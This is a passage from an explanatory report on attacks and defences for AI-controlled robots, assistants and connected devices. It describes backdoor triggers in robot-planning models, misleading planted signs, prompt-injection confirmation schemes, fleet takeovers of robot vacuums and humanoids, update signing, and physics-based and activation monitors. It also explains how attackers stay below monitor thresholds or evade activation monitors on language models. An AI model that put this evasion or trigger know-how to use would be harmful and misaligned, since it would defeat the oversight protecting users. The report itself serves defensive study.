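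Researchers at Binghamton University in New York State also studied language models that plan a robot's actions, but in their work the attacker tampers with the model beforehand. *MuTRAP* (2025) describes a backdoor activated by trigger words in the owner's command and reports high success rates for several triggers. In a demonstration described by Van Wonderen (2026) in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, the researchers told a robot to cut an apple and added a meaningless two-letter code, and the robot cut a model hand instead.

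This is not prompt injection, because the code has no effect on a model that hasn't been tampered with. The attacker has to supply or alter the model and then get the code into a command. The first step is plausible because, as one of the researchers warned in a press release that Van Wonderen quotes, many robotics companies don't train their own language models and might use somebody else's.

The group uses the same defence against both kinds of attack. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, have a second language model judge the plan before the robot carries it out. They built a collection of harmless and malicious plans, with the harmful steps hidden to varying degrees. The judge has to track how objects and rooms change from step to step. For example, packing somebody's medicine in a cardboard box may be harmless, but not if a later step throws the box away.

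Checking the plan can catch a bad instruction no matter how it got in. But the judge is also a language model. If it reads the same messages and signs as the planner, planted text can target both. If both models come from the same supplier, they could share a backdoor.

### Real and false road signs

A robot that ignored all writing would be immune to planted signs, but it would also drive past a real "road closed" sign. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether models follow helpful text and ignore misleading text. Without a defence, few did both. In one comparison, GPT-4o followed 65.0% of the helpful notices and 8.0% of the misleading ones. GPT-5 followed only 3.7% of the helpful notices and none of the misleading ones, so it would have looked very safe in a test that used only misleading signs.

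Their defence, published in April 2026, makes three calls to a model. The first lists all the text and symbols in the picture. The second compares them with the user's instruction and decides whether they are helpful or misleading, using rules written for the type of task. The third makes the plan. It ignores the text and follows the user if the text was judged misleading, but follows the text instead of the user's instruction if it was judged helpful, so one wrong judgement can give an attacker control of the plan.

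Across image editing and simulated household tasks, misleading text succeeded in 2.46% of cases on average with the defence. Most of the seven models followed more than 95% of the helpful notices, although DeepSeek managed only 38% in one comparison. The alternatives show what the extra calls gain. These results are for GPT-4o as an image editor, over seven ways of presenting the planted text:

| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
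|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7–28.7% | 17.3–65.0% |
| Conventional text recognition | 0.9–5.3% | 23.7–35.7% |
| Text transcribed by a vision-language model | 2.2–13.8% | 65.0–78.0% |
| Filter that removes all embedded instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Three-step defence | 0.7–5.3% | 80.7–100% |

Helpful text in these tests meant copyright notices and requests not to edit a picture. Chang and colleagues tested traffic signs only in individual examples made from edited street photographs. In one, the user told the car to drive forward past a "road closed" sign. The unprotected model drove on, and the protected one stopped. In the other, a roadside advertisement contained the words "turn right" and an arrow. The unprotected model turned right, and the protected one continued straight. The defence also rejected a rooftop sign modelled on the one in *CHAI*, because the picture showed people standing on the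 roof.

These examples leave out the hardest case, a convincing "road closed" sign that an attacker has put on an open road. An advertisement looks different from a traffic sign, and people visible on a roof show that it is not safe to land there, but nothing in the picture would reveal that a good copy of an official sign is fake. Human drivers would stop for it too. To do better, a car would need another source, such as the road authority's list of closures, but that list might not yet include a real closure for a burst pipe reported ten minutes ago.

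Three calls in a row also take time. If each took half a second, the defence would take one second longer than a single call, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 14 metres in that time. The defence is also weak against an attacker who knows the model's weights and uses a faint pattern without words. In digital tests, such patterns still succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases.

### Comparing the defences

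Filters are the easiest defence to add. Samarakoon and colleagues compared a warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene, a second call that checks the plan, and a program that covers all text before the model receives the picture. The notes then succeeded as follows:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
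| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text covered | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the three defences made the robot worse at sorting fruit, but that task doesn't require reading. A robot that fetches medicine has to read the label, so covering all text would make it useless or dangerous. The warning was much less effective with GPT-4o than with Gemini, and two of the notes still worked every time with one of the commands. The team did not test notes designed to get past the defences, so an attacker who knows about the warning might do better.

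Confirmation leaves the decision to the owner. If the assistant asks whether it should open a window just after the owner has thanked it, the request is obviously out of place. The owner may still approve it out of habit. If a filter misses a share *m* of planted commands and the owner approves a share *u* of the resulting requests without reading them, and the two are independent,

*m × u*

of the commands get through. With *m* at 5% and *u* at 50%, that is 2.5%. If the owner approves everything, it is 5%, and the confirmations have achieved nothing except to annoy the owner. Nassi and colleagues recommend confirmations but did not measure how people respond to them, so realistic values of *u* would have to come from other studies.

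The number of confirmation requests probably matters a great deal. An owner who gives 20 device commands a day would face 7,300 requests a year if the assistant always asked. If it asked only when an action might have come from outside text, and that happened twice a day, the owner would see 730 requests a year, still including the one for the planted boiler command. Confirmations should also appear on a screen, because an attacker who can play a voice command can also play the word "yes".

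To ask less often, the assistant must track where its instructions came from. Nassi and colleagues propose that after reading outside data, the assistant should need the owner's approval to start another agent, open an app or save anything to its long-term memory. This rule must last for the rest of the conversation, since the planted text in their attack takes effect only after a later message. They also suggest carrying out each request twice, once with the outside data and once without, and asking the owner if the resulting actions differ. This would catch a boiler command hidden in an invitation. But it would also interrupt an owner who wants the heating on before their first meeting, because the assistant needs the calendar to know when that meeting is.

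Tracking sources is less useful for a robot on the street, because every sign comes from outside. Burbano and colleagues see a similar limit to authentication. A smart speaker could accept commands only from household members, but a car also has to obey a road worker it has never encountered.

Narrow permissions limit the damage even if the model is completely deceived. In the Gemini study, three of the 14 scenarios needed access to home devices and six needed the ability to open apps on the phone. An assistant without either permission would have been open to only the other five, and none of the four critical scenarios would have been possible. An attacker could still have made it insult the owner, change the calendar or show a phishing link. But the owner of such an assistant can't use it to control the house or open apps. A less drastic choice would be to let it control lights but not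 windows and locks. Nassi and colleagues advise owners to limit permissions, but they don't rely on owners doing so, because most aren't security experts.

Some of their other proposals help only if somebody is paying attention. A countdown with a cancel button doesn't help when nobody is home. A button that reverses the action can close a window again, but it can't undo the theft of emails.

Vehicles could allow written signs to make them drive more cautiously, but not less. For example, a sign might be allowed to make a car slow down or stop, but never to cancel braking for a pedestrian. This rule would have blocked the robot-car attack, in which a sign caused the model to drive towards an obstacle. Detours would remain difficult, because a real sign may have to send the car onto a different road. An attacker could also still stop the car with a false "road closed" sign, which could endanger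 the passengers if the attacker is waiting there.

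## Access through manufacturers' servers and updates

An attacker who can use the manufacturer's server can control devices without tricking an assistant or holding up a sign, because devices are designed to carry out the server's commands. One server may control every unit of a product. In 2026, researchers used credentials from their own devices or accounts to reach other people's robots. They exploited ordinary software faults, mostly missing permission checks, rather than attacking a model, but someone who gains full control of a device can usually change its model too.

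### How one server runs a fleet

Home routers normally block connections from outside, so a robot vacuum opens a connection to its manufacturer's server and keeps it open. The server often runs a message broker, a program that relays short messages through named channels called topics. The vacuum publishes its position and battery level to its own topic, the owner's app reads them there, and commands travel back the same way. The server can also use the connection to send notice of a new software version and where to download it.

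A broker should check which device is connecting (authentication) and which topics that device may use (authorisation). Authentication usually relies on a secret key or certificate stored inside the device. If the authorisation check is missing, a genuine certificate from one vacuum works for every vacuum in the fleet. In a fleet of 7,000, an attacker could therefore reach all of them after buying one vacuum and extracting its certificate.

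### DJI's vacuums

In February 2026, the engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicates with DJI's servers, and extracted the vacuum's security token. According to Fortune (2026), the token was meant to prove that he owned one device, but the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 in 24 countries. He could access their cameras, microphones and floor plans.

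A journalist watched part of this live for The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 devices and collected over 100,000 messages, including data on which rooms the vacuums were cleaning and what obstacles they had met. He used the 14-digit serial number of a review unit that the journalist's colleague had to retrieve an accurate floor plan of a home in another country. By then DJI had blocked access to other people's cameras and controls, so he demonstrated the video on his own vacuum. He says he had earlier tested remote control and live video with a friend.

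DroneXL (2026) reports that the broker had no access controls for individual topics, so any client with a valid login could subscribe to all of them. DJI admitted a permission error but stressed that the connections were encrypted. Encryption protects a message on its way to the broker, but the broker then delivers it in readable form to every subscriber, so encryption did not prevent this access.

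DJI says it discovered the fault itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. Its first fix, on 8 February, missed some of its servers, and it released a second on 10 February. About half an hour before the demonstration, the company had told The Verge that the problem was resolved. DJI also says that nearly all the access it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions", but owners cannot check this.

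Azdoufal had also found a way to view his own vacuum's video without its PIN. DJI fixed that flaw by late February and paid a researcher $30,000 for a single discovery, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026). SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that the company didn't specify which discovery earned the money. Azdoufal had found another flaw that The Verge's journalist considered too serious to describe until DJI had more time to fix it, and the company did not immediately promise a fix.

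### SharkNinja's vacuums

The fault in Shark vacuums, made by SharkNinja, went further because it let an attacker run programs on other people's devices. A researcher known as tokay0 opened a vacuum he had bought and copied its certificate, which worked for Shark devices throughout the same AWS region, the group of data centres that served them. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares this to a private inbox to which other vacuums can also send commands. The vacuums accepted operating-system commands in an ordinary message field and ran them with full privileges.

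To prove it, tokay0 bought a second vacuum of a different model, took control of it with the first one's certificate and watched its camera feed as it drove around. He attacked only devices he owned. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that he also monitored one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of these, 673,816, or 44%, sent a reply that he takes as a sign the device runs such commands. This is an estimate of how many vacuums he could have attacked, not evidence that anyone attacked them.

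The second vacuum's own certificate had the correct restrictions, so the vacuum could be attacked but not used to attack others. The Hacker News describes its software as several years newer, which suggests that SharkNinja had corrected the rules for new devices and left the old certificates in use. CyberInsider calls the software older, which would mean that the company introduced the mistake later. In either case, a routine check could have found the mistake, because Amazon's auditing service for connected devices looks for this kind of rule and rates it as critical.

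According to tokay0, he sent SharkNinja the details on 11 March. On 3 July the company promised to give him a completion date by 10 July, but he never received one, and he published his findings on 13 July. SharkNinja patched the flaw on 20 July, according to *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). That was 131 days after the detailed report and seven days after publication. Publication may have sped up the repair, although the company could already have scheduled it.

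A day later, SharkNinja said it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. The company could correct the permissions on the server without owners having to install anything. If it changed nothing else, the vacuums will still run commands from anyone who gains control of the server itself.

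### Unitree's humanoid robots

The Unitree G1 is a humanoid robot that costs about $20,000. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) summarises how the researcher Olivier Laflamme took control of one over Bluetooth after about three months of work. Any nearby device could request an encrypted copy of the robot's secret key. Only Unitree's server could decrypt the key, but it did so for any logged-in user without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme used the key and further flaws in the robot's Bluetooth and Wi-Fi software to gain full control.

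A hijacked robot could then attack the next G1 in Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this with two robots in one room, so it isn't known how far such an attack would spread through a warehouse. In September 2025, IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* had reported a similar Bluetooth flaw in two of Unitree's four-legged models and two of its humanoid models.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its server in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report. The flaws in the robot itself took longer to fix. On 28 August, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) could not confirm that any released software version fixed them. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., December 2026) says that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, but that Laflamme has not tested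 it. Each owner has to install that version, unlike the server fix, which protected all the robots at once.

### What this access means for a model

The DJI fault exposed camera pictures and some of the outputs of the vacuums' models, such as the obstacles and rooms they had identified. An attacker could use these to learn which objects a model misidentifies and where to place an adversarial pattern. Reading the vacuums' messages doesn't change a model's weights or reveal the model file, though an attacker can look for the file on a vacuum of their own.

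An attacker with full control of a device can replace the model file, change the model's confidence thresholds or feed it old pictures, unless a separate part of the hardware prevents this. Laflamme lists swapping or backdooring the G1's image-recognition models among the possible consequences, along with disabling collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms. Neither he nor tokay0 is reported to have altered a model.

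Attackers often would not need to alter the AI model. Hackers who took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 used them to chase people's pets and shout racist slurs through the speakers, according to The Verge. Hollister (2026), in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower*, writes that a hacker ran him over with a robot lawn mower, one of thousands that were easy to hijack. Such attacks are hard to overlook, but a model that has stopped recognising one particular person is much less conspicuous and may stay on the device after the manufacturer has repaired the server. After a fault like Shark's, a manufacturer should therefore check the model files on its devices as well as correct the permissions.

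These faults did not give anyone the manufacturer's original model or the key that signs updates. A later official update would probably overwrite an altered model, unless the attacker had blocked updates. If a manufacturer trains future models on recordings from customers' devices, an attacker who can impersonate those devices might also slip false recordings into the training data. None of the published accounts describes such an attack.

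### Signing a model update

A device should replace its model with an updated one only after checking that the file is genuine, current and meant for that device. The manufacturer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints with a private key. The device verifies the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the fingerprints to compare them with the list, and rejects the update if either check fails.

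The list has to include the labels, thresholds and preprocessing settings, since an attacker can change a camera's behaviour by altering only these. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing specification, published in 2025, takes this approach. It covers all of a model's files with one signature, which is stored separately so that it works with any model format. Developers can sign with their own key or with Sigstore, a service that ties a short-lived certificate to an identity such as an email address and records the signing in a public log. A robot maker that downloads a base model can then confirm who published it, but a model with a backdoor can still have a valid signature.

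Updates need a signature even when they are encrypted. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes how Unitree protected its updates with an encryption key that attackers could recover, which let them alter an update that the robot would trust. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products in February 2026, although there was no publicly documented way to get an altered package into the update process.

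### Separate keys

If a manufacturer signs every update with one key on one server, an intruder on that server can send malicious updates to the whole fleet. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute designed Uptane, an update framework for cars that splits signing between two repositories. The image repository holds the software and signs a description of each file, normally with keys kept offline. The director repository, which is online, selects the files each car should install. A control unit that performs full verification installs a file only if the signed descriptions from both repositories match. Small control units may check only the director's signature, which makes them more vulnerable.

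Each repository has further keys for separate jobs. A timestamp key confirms at short intervals which release information is current, and a root key authorises the other keys and can replace them after a theft. The manufacturer can also require several root keys at once. If each of three keys has a probability *p* of being stolen, independently of the others, and two are needed, the chance that a thief gets enough of them is

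*3p² − 2p³*

With *p* at 1%, that is about 0.03%. Two keys on the same laptop would provide hardly any of this protection.

The table shows what a thief could do with each key under Uptane's full verification, except in the first three rows, which concern keys outside it:

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What still protects the device |
|---|---|---|
| One device's key, correct permissions | Impersonate that device | The server refuses access to the others |
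| One device's key, permissions as at SharkNinja | Send commands to other devices, bypassing the update process | Nothing in the update process |
| Update encryption key | Read the model, and alter it if the device has no signature check | A separate signature |
| Timestamp key | Hide new releases, if the thief also controls the connection | The installed version keeps running, and false files fail the other checks |
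| Director's keys | Choose among genuine releases or withhold them | The image repository's signature blocks altered files |
| Image repository's keys | Sign an altered model | The director has not told any car to install it |
| Signing keys of both repositories | Install an altered model | The manufacturer can replace the keys, but perhaps too late |
| Enough root keys of both repositories | Replace all the other keys and install an altered model | No remote check, so cars may need a workshop visit |

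### Version checks and rollback

A genuine model file can still be the wrong one for a device. Its signed description should name the hardware, runtime version and settings that belong to the model, so that the device doesn't combine a new model with old thresholds.

Suppose version 7 of a doorbell's model fails to detect people who carry a certain pattern, and version 8 corrects this. Version 7 still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it and bring the weakness back. The device prevents this rollback by storing the lowest version number it will accept in a counter that can only go up. Once the counter reaches 8, the device rejects version 7. The counter needs protected hardware, because an intruder with full control of the device could otherwise reset it.

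An attacker who controls the connection can also hide the release of version 8 from the car. Uptane's release information therefore has an expiry date, so a car that receives nothing newer can detect that its information is out of date. This requires a clock that the attacker can't set back. It also requires a decision about cars that spend months offline in an underground garage, which should still drive but shouldn't treat their software as current.

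### Staged release and recovery

A manufacturer can send a new model to a small group of devices first and watch for problems. If a fault occurs on one device in 1,000, a first group of 10,000 will almost certainly contain at least one case, since

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%*

Someone must also report the fault. If each affected owner has only a 1% chance of recognising and reporting it, the chance of at least one report falls to about 10%. Automatic statistics will usually record a crash or a dead battery, but not a doorbell's failure to detect a visitor. A backdoor with a rare trigger could pass through every stage.

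Many devices keep two copies of their software so that they can recover from a failed update. The new version replaces the unused copy, and the device restarts with it and runs a short test. If the test fails, the device returns to the old copy. A model could be tested on a few stored pictures with known answers, which would reveal a damaged file or the wrong settings. Two copies of a quantised model the size of openpilot's Cinque would take up about 764 megabytes, too much for many cheap devices. These can instead keep a small recovery program that downloads a working version.

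Recovering from a bad update can require going back to the old version, which rollback protection blocks. The device should therefore raise its version counter only after the new model has run without trouble for a while. If a serious fault appears later, the manufacturer can sign the old weights again under a higher version number. That also restores their known weaknesses, so the manufacturer has to weigh those against the new model's fault.

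### Devices whose support has ended

All this depends on a company that still maintains its servers, keys and software. After support ends, server faults may still be fixable while the server runs, but flaws in the device remain, and nobody retrains its model against new adversarial patterns. If the signing key is stolen years later, there may be no one left to replace it.

Newer products also have poor repair rates. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database that lists 255 flaws specific to robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 127 of them, or 49.8%, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for flaws in AI software. Some of the others may have been fixed without public notice.

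Before a manufacturer ends support, it can reduce the risk by publishing the end date in advance, releasing a last update that switches off remote commands, and letting owners control the device over their home network. It also has to keep the signing keys safe or destroy them, and keep the internet addresses that old devices still contact. Otherwise a stranger could register an expired address and wait for the devices to connect, although a device that checks the server's certificate properly would refuse. Owners can disconnect an unsupported vacuum from Wi-Fi, but they can no longer use the app, and a security camera without a connection can't send alerts.

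### Searching for flaws with AI

Akamai used AI tools to examine the software of legacy Vivotek cameras and found a new flaw that affects dozens of models. The tools also helped its researchers build a working attack and a software file that passed the cameras' validation checks. AI may make it worthwhile to examine old products that were too unprofitable to study by hand.

According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Claude models found 11 of 21 known bugs without hints in a December 2026 test by their developer, the AI company Anthropic. The models may have seen some of these bugs in their training data. They also found new flaws, which they can't have remembered, including one in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design.

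None of these results measures how much time AI saved. Azdoufal's assistant decoded DJI's protocol for him, but the permission error was easy to find once he was connected. A fair test would give similar teams the same unfamiliar devices, with and without AI, and count the hours until each found a working attack. AI is plausibly shortening the search, and it clearly lets people with less experience attempt one. Manufacturers' response times are easier to measure. SharkNinja took more than four months to correct a permission rule that an automated audit could have flagged.

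## Detecting attacks while the device runs

A device with genuine, up-to-date software can still receive false sensor data or record a misleading pattern with its camera. Researchers have therefore built monitors that look for signs of an attack in a vehicle's movements, a model's internal activity or network traffic. An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough to act on and false alarms are rare enough that people still take it seriously.

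### Comparing the sensors with physics

Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always has because it obeys physical laws. A drone can't jump ten metres sideways in a tenth of a second, for example. A monitor uses such laws to predict the next sensor reading. If a vehicle has position *p₀*, speed *v₀* and acceleration *a₀*, and friction and air resistance are negligible, then 0.1 seconds later

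*p₁ = p₀ + 0.1v₀*

*v₁ = v₀ + 0.1a₀*

The monitor can predict the acceleration from the motor commands. The residual *r* is the difference between the measured and predicted acceleration.

Sensors are noisy, so one large residual proves little. A common rule, known as CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), therefore accumulates the residuals:

*S(k) = max(0, S(k − 1) + |r(k)| − b)*

Here *k* counts the readings, and *b* is an allowance for ordinary errors. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. Because *S* can't fall below zero, a long quiet period can't offset the errors from a later attack.

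Suppose a drone measures its speed ten times a second, with *b* at 0.2 m/s and *h* at 1 m/s. A residual of 0.5 m/s adds 0.3 to *S* each time, so the alarm goes off at the fourth reading, after 0.4 seconds. A residual of 0.21 m/s adds only 0.01, so the alarm takes about ten seconds.

### An attack the rule never catches

Now suppose the drone is hovering, there is no noise, and the attacker adds a false 0.2 m/s towards the east to the measured velocity. The flight controller cancels the apparent movement by flying west at 0.2 m/s, which brings the measured velocity back to zero. The monitor predicts from the motor commands that the drone is moving west at 0.2 m/s, so the residual is 0.2 and

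*S = max(0, 0 + 0.2 − 0.2) = 0*

The alarm never sounds, and after a minute the drone is 0.2 × 60 = 12 metres from where it should be.

An attacker who knows both settings can do slightly better by starting with a single error of *h + b* and then holding the residual at *b*. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, derived this as the worst case for the rule. If the readings are *Δt* apart, the displacement that an attacker can cause in time *t* without an alarm is at most

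*bt + hΔt*

In the example, that is 12 metres plus 10 centimetres. Halving *h* would save 5 centimetres, and halving *b* would save 6 metres.

Real monitors may leave the attacker more room than this, because many correct their predictions with the latest sensor readings, so they follow a gradual error, as satellite navigation does. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual detectors respond well to sudden offsets but miss a slow drift until it is large.

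### What tighter limits cost

The developers can't simply lower *b*, because the speed readings are noisy. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the average size of the residual is about 0.16 m/s even without an attack. With *b* at 0.1, *S* would grow by an average of 0.06 per reading and cause a false alarm in under two seconds. With *b* at 0.2, *S* tends to shrink, but chance runs of large residuals would still push it past 1 every few minutes. Raising *h* to 5 would make such runs extremely rare and allow only another 40 centimetres of drift, but sudden attacks would take about five times as long to detect.

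A monitor can also use several time scales. CUSUM counts every residual as positive, so noise in opposite directions adds up. If the monitor averages the residuals with their signs, most of the noise cancels out:

*M(k) = λr(k) + (1 − λ)M(k − 1)*

With *λ* at 0.01, the noise in *M* is about 7% of the noise in *r*. A constant error in *r* eventually appears in *M* in full, reaching 63% of its final value after about 100 readings. In the drone example, the noise would fall to 0.014 m/s. An alarm limit of five times this noise level would reduce the undetected drift from 12 to about 4 metres a minute.

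Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VIMU*, run CUSUM to catch sudden attacks alongside an average of this kind to catch persistent ones. Each additional check adds false alarms, though, and averaging doesn't remove errors in the physical model. If the model doesn't account for a steady wind, the residual will look much like that of a slow attack.

Changing the checks makes it harder for an attacker to stay just below the limit. If a drone varies *b* at random between 0.15 and 0.25, an attacker who can't tell the current value has to stay below 0.15. This causes more false alarms whenever the limit is strict. In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed another method, which adds small secret variations to the motor commands and checks that they show up in the sensor readings. A replayed recording won't contain them. But the check can miss an attacker who adds a small offset to the true readings, because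 the variations are still there. The extra movement may also use energy and make a drone's video less steady.

### Tests on drones and small cars

SAVIOR describes a drone's motion with 12 equations and fits unknown values, such as the thrust of the propellers, to recorded flights once per drone. The team tested the monitor on an Intel Aero drone, on a model-sized car that follows a line with its camera, and in a flight simulator. In one example, the monitor detected false GPS positions after 0.2 seconds. In another, false camera images shifted the line by half a metre, and the monitor raised the alarm after 0.1 seconds. Software inside the vehicles replaced the sensor data, so these tests don't show whether an attacker could produce the same errors from outside.

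Quinonez and colleagues compared SAVIOR with an earlier monitor by Choi and colleagues, described in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*. The earlier monitor uses simpler linear equations and adds up errors within fixed time windows. On the drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%. The earlier monitor had a false-alarm rate of about 40% when it reached a similar detection rate.

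The difference also mattered when attackers knew how the monitor worked. In a 20-second attack on the altitude reading, the attacker kept each monitor's score just below its threshold. The drone with the earlier monitor crashed, while the one with SAVIOR changed height slightly and returned to the right altitude afterwards.

Simulated gusts of wind set off false alarms in SAVIOR. A wind sensor prevented these alarms in the simulation, but the real flights had too little wind to confirm this outdoors. The monitor used about 5.4% of the drone's processor time and just over 2% of the car's, which seems acceptable.

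Later work found that SAVIOR's detection rule still missed some attacks. Vibrations make a drone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, so noisy that CUSUM needs a large *b*. Wang, Sun and colleagues could crash a drone without an alarm by adding only 0.04 radians per second (about 2.3 degrees per second) to the gyroscope's readings. They report that the combination with averaging detects more of these hidden attacks than SAVIOR's rule and two older ones.

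A strong gyroscope attack can also crash a drone within a single sampling interval, before any accumulated score can grow. *VIMU* therefore delays new readings briefly so that the monitor can discard them before they affect the drone's estimate of its motion. The delay makes the prediction slightly less accurate and CUSUM somewhat more prone to false alarms. *MARS* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also combines quick detection of attacks on motion sensors with a way to keep the drone flying.

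Detection rates depend heavily on the attack and the noise. In one comparison in *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025), CUSUM scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on measures that run from 0 to 1, while a learned classifier scored between 0.69 and 0.88. Both results are much weaker than SAVIOR's near-perfect detection, and a company can't assume that either paper's results apply to its own drone. Quinonez and colleagues point out a practical disadvantage of learned detectors, which is that their alarms don't show which physical law the readings appear to violate.

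Some attacks evade checks that compare sensor readings with physics. In *ConfuSense*, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2025) changed the sensors' settings instead of continuously feeding in false readings. This could stall the software that estimates a drone's position and stop all control calculations. They crashed a drone or moved it more than 30 metres off course, and the existing countermeasures they tried couldn't handle the attack. When the software stalls, a residual monitor may have nothing to compare, so the drone also needs a simple check that new data keeps arriving.

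Malware can attack a drone's control system directly. Muneeba Asif, a researcher on the SHIELD recovery system, argues in heise online's *SHIELD* that a detector limited to the sensors therefore misses part of the problem. Malware could also switch off the software that monitors the drone. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) addresses this by isolating parts of the drone's software from each other and monitoring the drone while it flies.

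A drone may also resist a small false signal without detecting it. *ARMOR* (2025) describes a learned controller that uses past readings to recognise gradual trends. The controller completed 87% of trials with GPS attacks and never crashed, while one of the controllers it was compared with completed 40% and crashed in half of them.

### Alarms on a car's internal network

The computers in a car exchange sensor readings and commands over an internal network, usually without checking who sent them. Monitors can learn what normal messages look like and raise an alarm when the values are inconsistent with one another. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) tests seven monitors in a simulation against an attacker who is already on this network and can alter one signal, the car's reported position in its lane. The attacker has recordings of normal traffic but doesn't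 know how the car or the monitors work.

The simulated car was a small electric vehicle driving at 20 km/h. Each monitor except the one for missing messages had its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of normal samples. The table shows how far the car strayed and how many samples the monitors flagged during each attack:

| Attack on the position signal | Largest displacement | Best of five learned monitors | Residual monitor | Missing-message monitor |
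|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes that imitate normal traffic | 1.25 m | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Random values | 24.88 m | 99.9% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Replayed recording | 23.17 m | 79.2% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Frozen value | 63.95 m | 66.2% | 4.6% | 0% |
| No messages | 1.02 m | 0% | 0.3% | 100% |

The attack in the first row moved the car past the edge of its lane, 0.9 metres from the centre, and kept it there for 9.21 of the 9.6 seconds. The residual monitor flagged fewer samples than in normal driving, because the software that estimates the car's position had gradually accepted the false values. An attacker who knew the car's equations and the monitor's statistics achieved the same displacement with at most 2.2% of samples flagged, so keeping the design secret would hardly have helped.

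The researchers treat an attack as undetected if it triggers alarms on up to 3% of samples. A monitor that counted alarms over several seconds might do better, since 2.4% of 9,600 samples is about 230 alarms, compared with 96 at the normal rate. But samples a thousandth of a second apart are nearly identical, so alarms come in clusters, which makes the higher count weaker evidence of an attack. The driving manoeuvre was also new to the monitors, which could have caused some of the extra alarms.

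### Monitoring activity inside the model

If a doorbell camera fails to detect a visitor, the laws of motion are little help. A monitor can instead examine the numbers inside the model while it processes a picture. The developers first run many ordinary pictures through the model and record the outputs of one layer. They calculate the average *μ* of these outputs and a matrix *Σ* that describes how they vary together. For a new picture with outputs *a*, the monitor computes

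*d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)*

If the outputs vary independently, *d²* is the sum of their squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. Two outputs that are 3 and 1 standard deviations from their averages give 9 + 1 = 10. A large total means the picture produces unusual activity. Lee and colleagues used this distance in 2018 to detect both adversarial and unfamiliar pictures. For a layer with 512 outputs, computing it takes roughly 260,000 multiplications per comparison, far fewer than most vision models need.

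An attacker who knows the monitor can add *d²* to the optimisation and look for a pattern that deceives the model while keeping its activity normal. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that defeated all ten detection methods they examined, although they worked with digital pictures. Bailey and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in language models when they tested monitors that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful requests. Their white-box attacks often reduced the detection rate from 100% to zero while making the model comply 90% of the time.

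A printed pattern that has to evade the monitor from every angle should be harder to design, so the monitor could still stop some attackers. But it can't distinguish an attack from an unusual but harmless image, so a doorbell camera would probably raise several false alarms at Halloween.

### Traffic from home devices

Home devices are easier to monitor from outside than laptops because their traffic is more regular. A router can record which servers a camera contacts, how much it sends and when, even if the contents are encrypted. In *N-BaIoT* (2018), Meidan and colleagues trained a separate model on the normal traffic of each of nine commercial devices, then infected the devices with Mirai and a similar program. The models detected every attack the devices launched, in about 0.2 seconds on average, and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of normal traffic.

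Hand-written rules can detect some attacks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes BRIoT, a tool that compares a device's behaviour with a specification of how it should behave. Manufacturer Usage Description, an internet standard from 2019, lets manufacturers publish a list of the connections a device needs so that the router can block all others. The router would then easily stop a doorbell that suddenly tried to contact thousands of unknown addresses.

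A list of allowed servers would not have stopped the access to DJI's vacuums, because their data went to the company's own servers as usual. A monitor might detect a change in the amount of data sent. Video at 1 megabit per second adds up to 7.5 megabytes a minute, far more than a vacuum needs to report its battery level. But the traffic looks the same when the owner is watching the video, so the router would need confirmation from the owner or the app.

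### A thousand false alarms a day

One false alarm per 1,000 hours sounds like a good result for a car. A driver who spends an hour a day on the road would get one about every 2.7 years. But a million such cars drive a million hours a day, which produces

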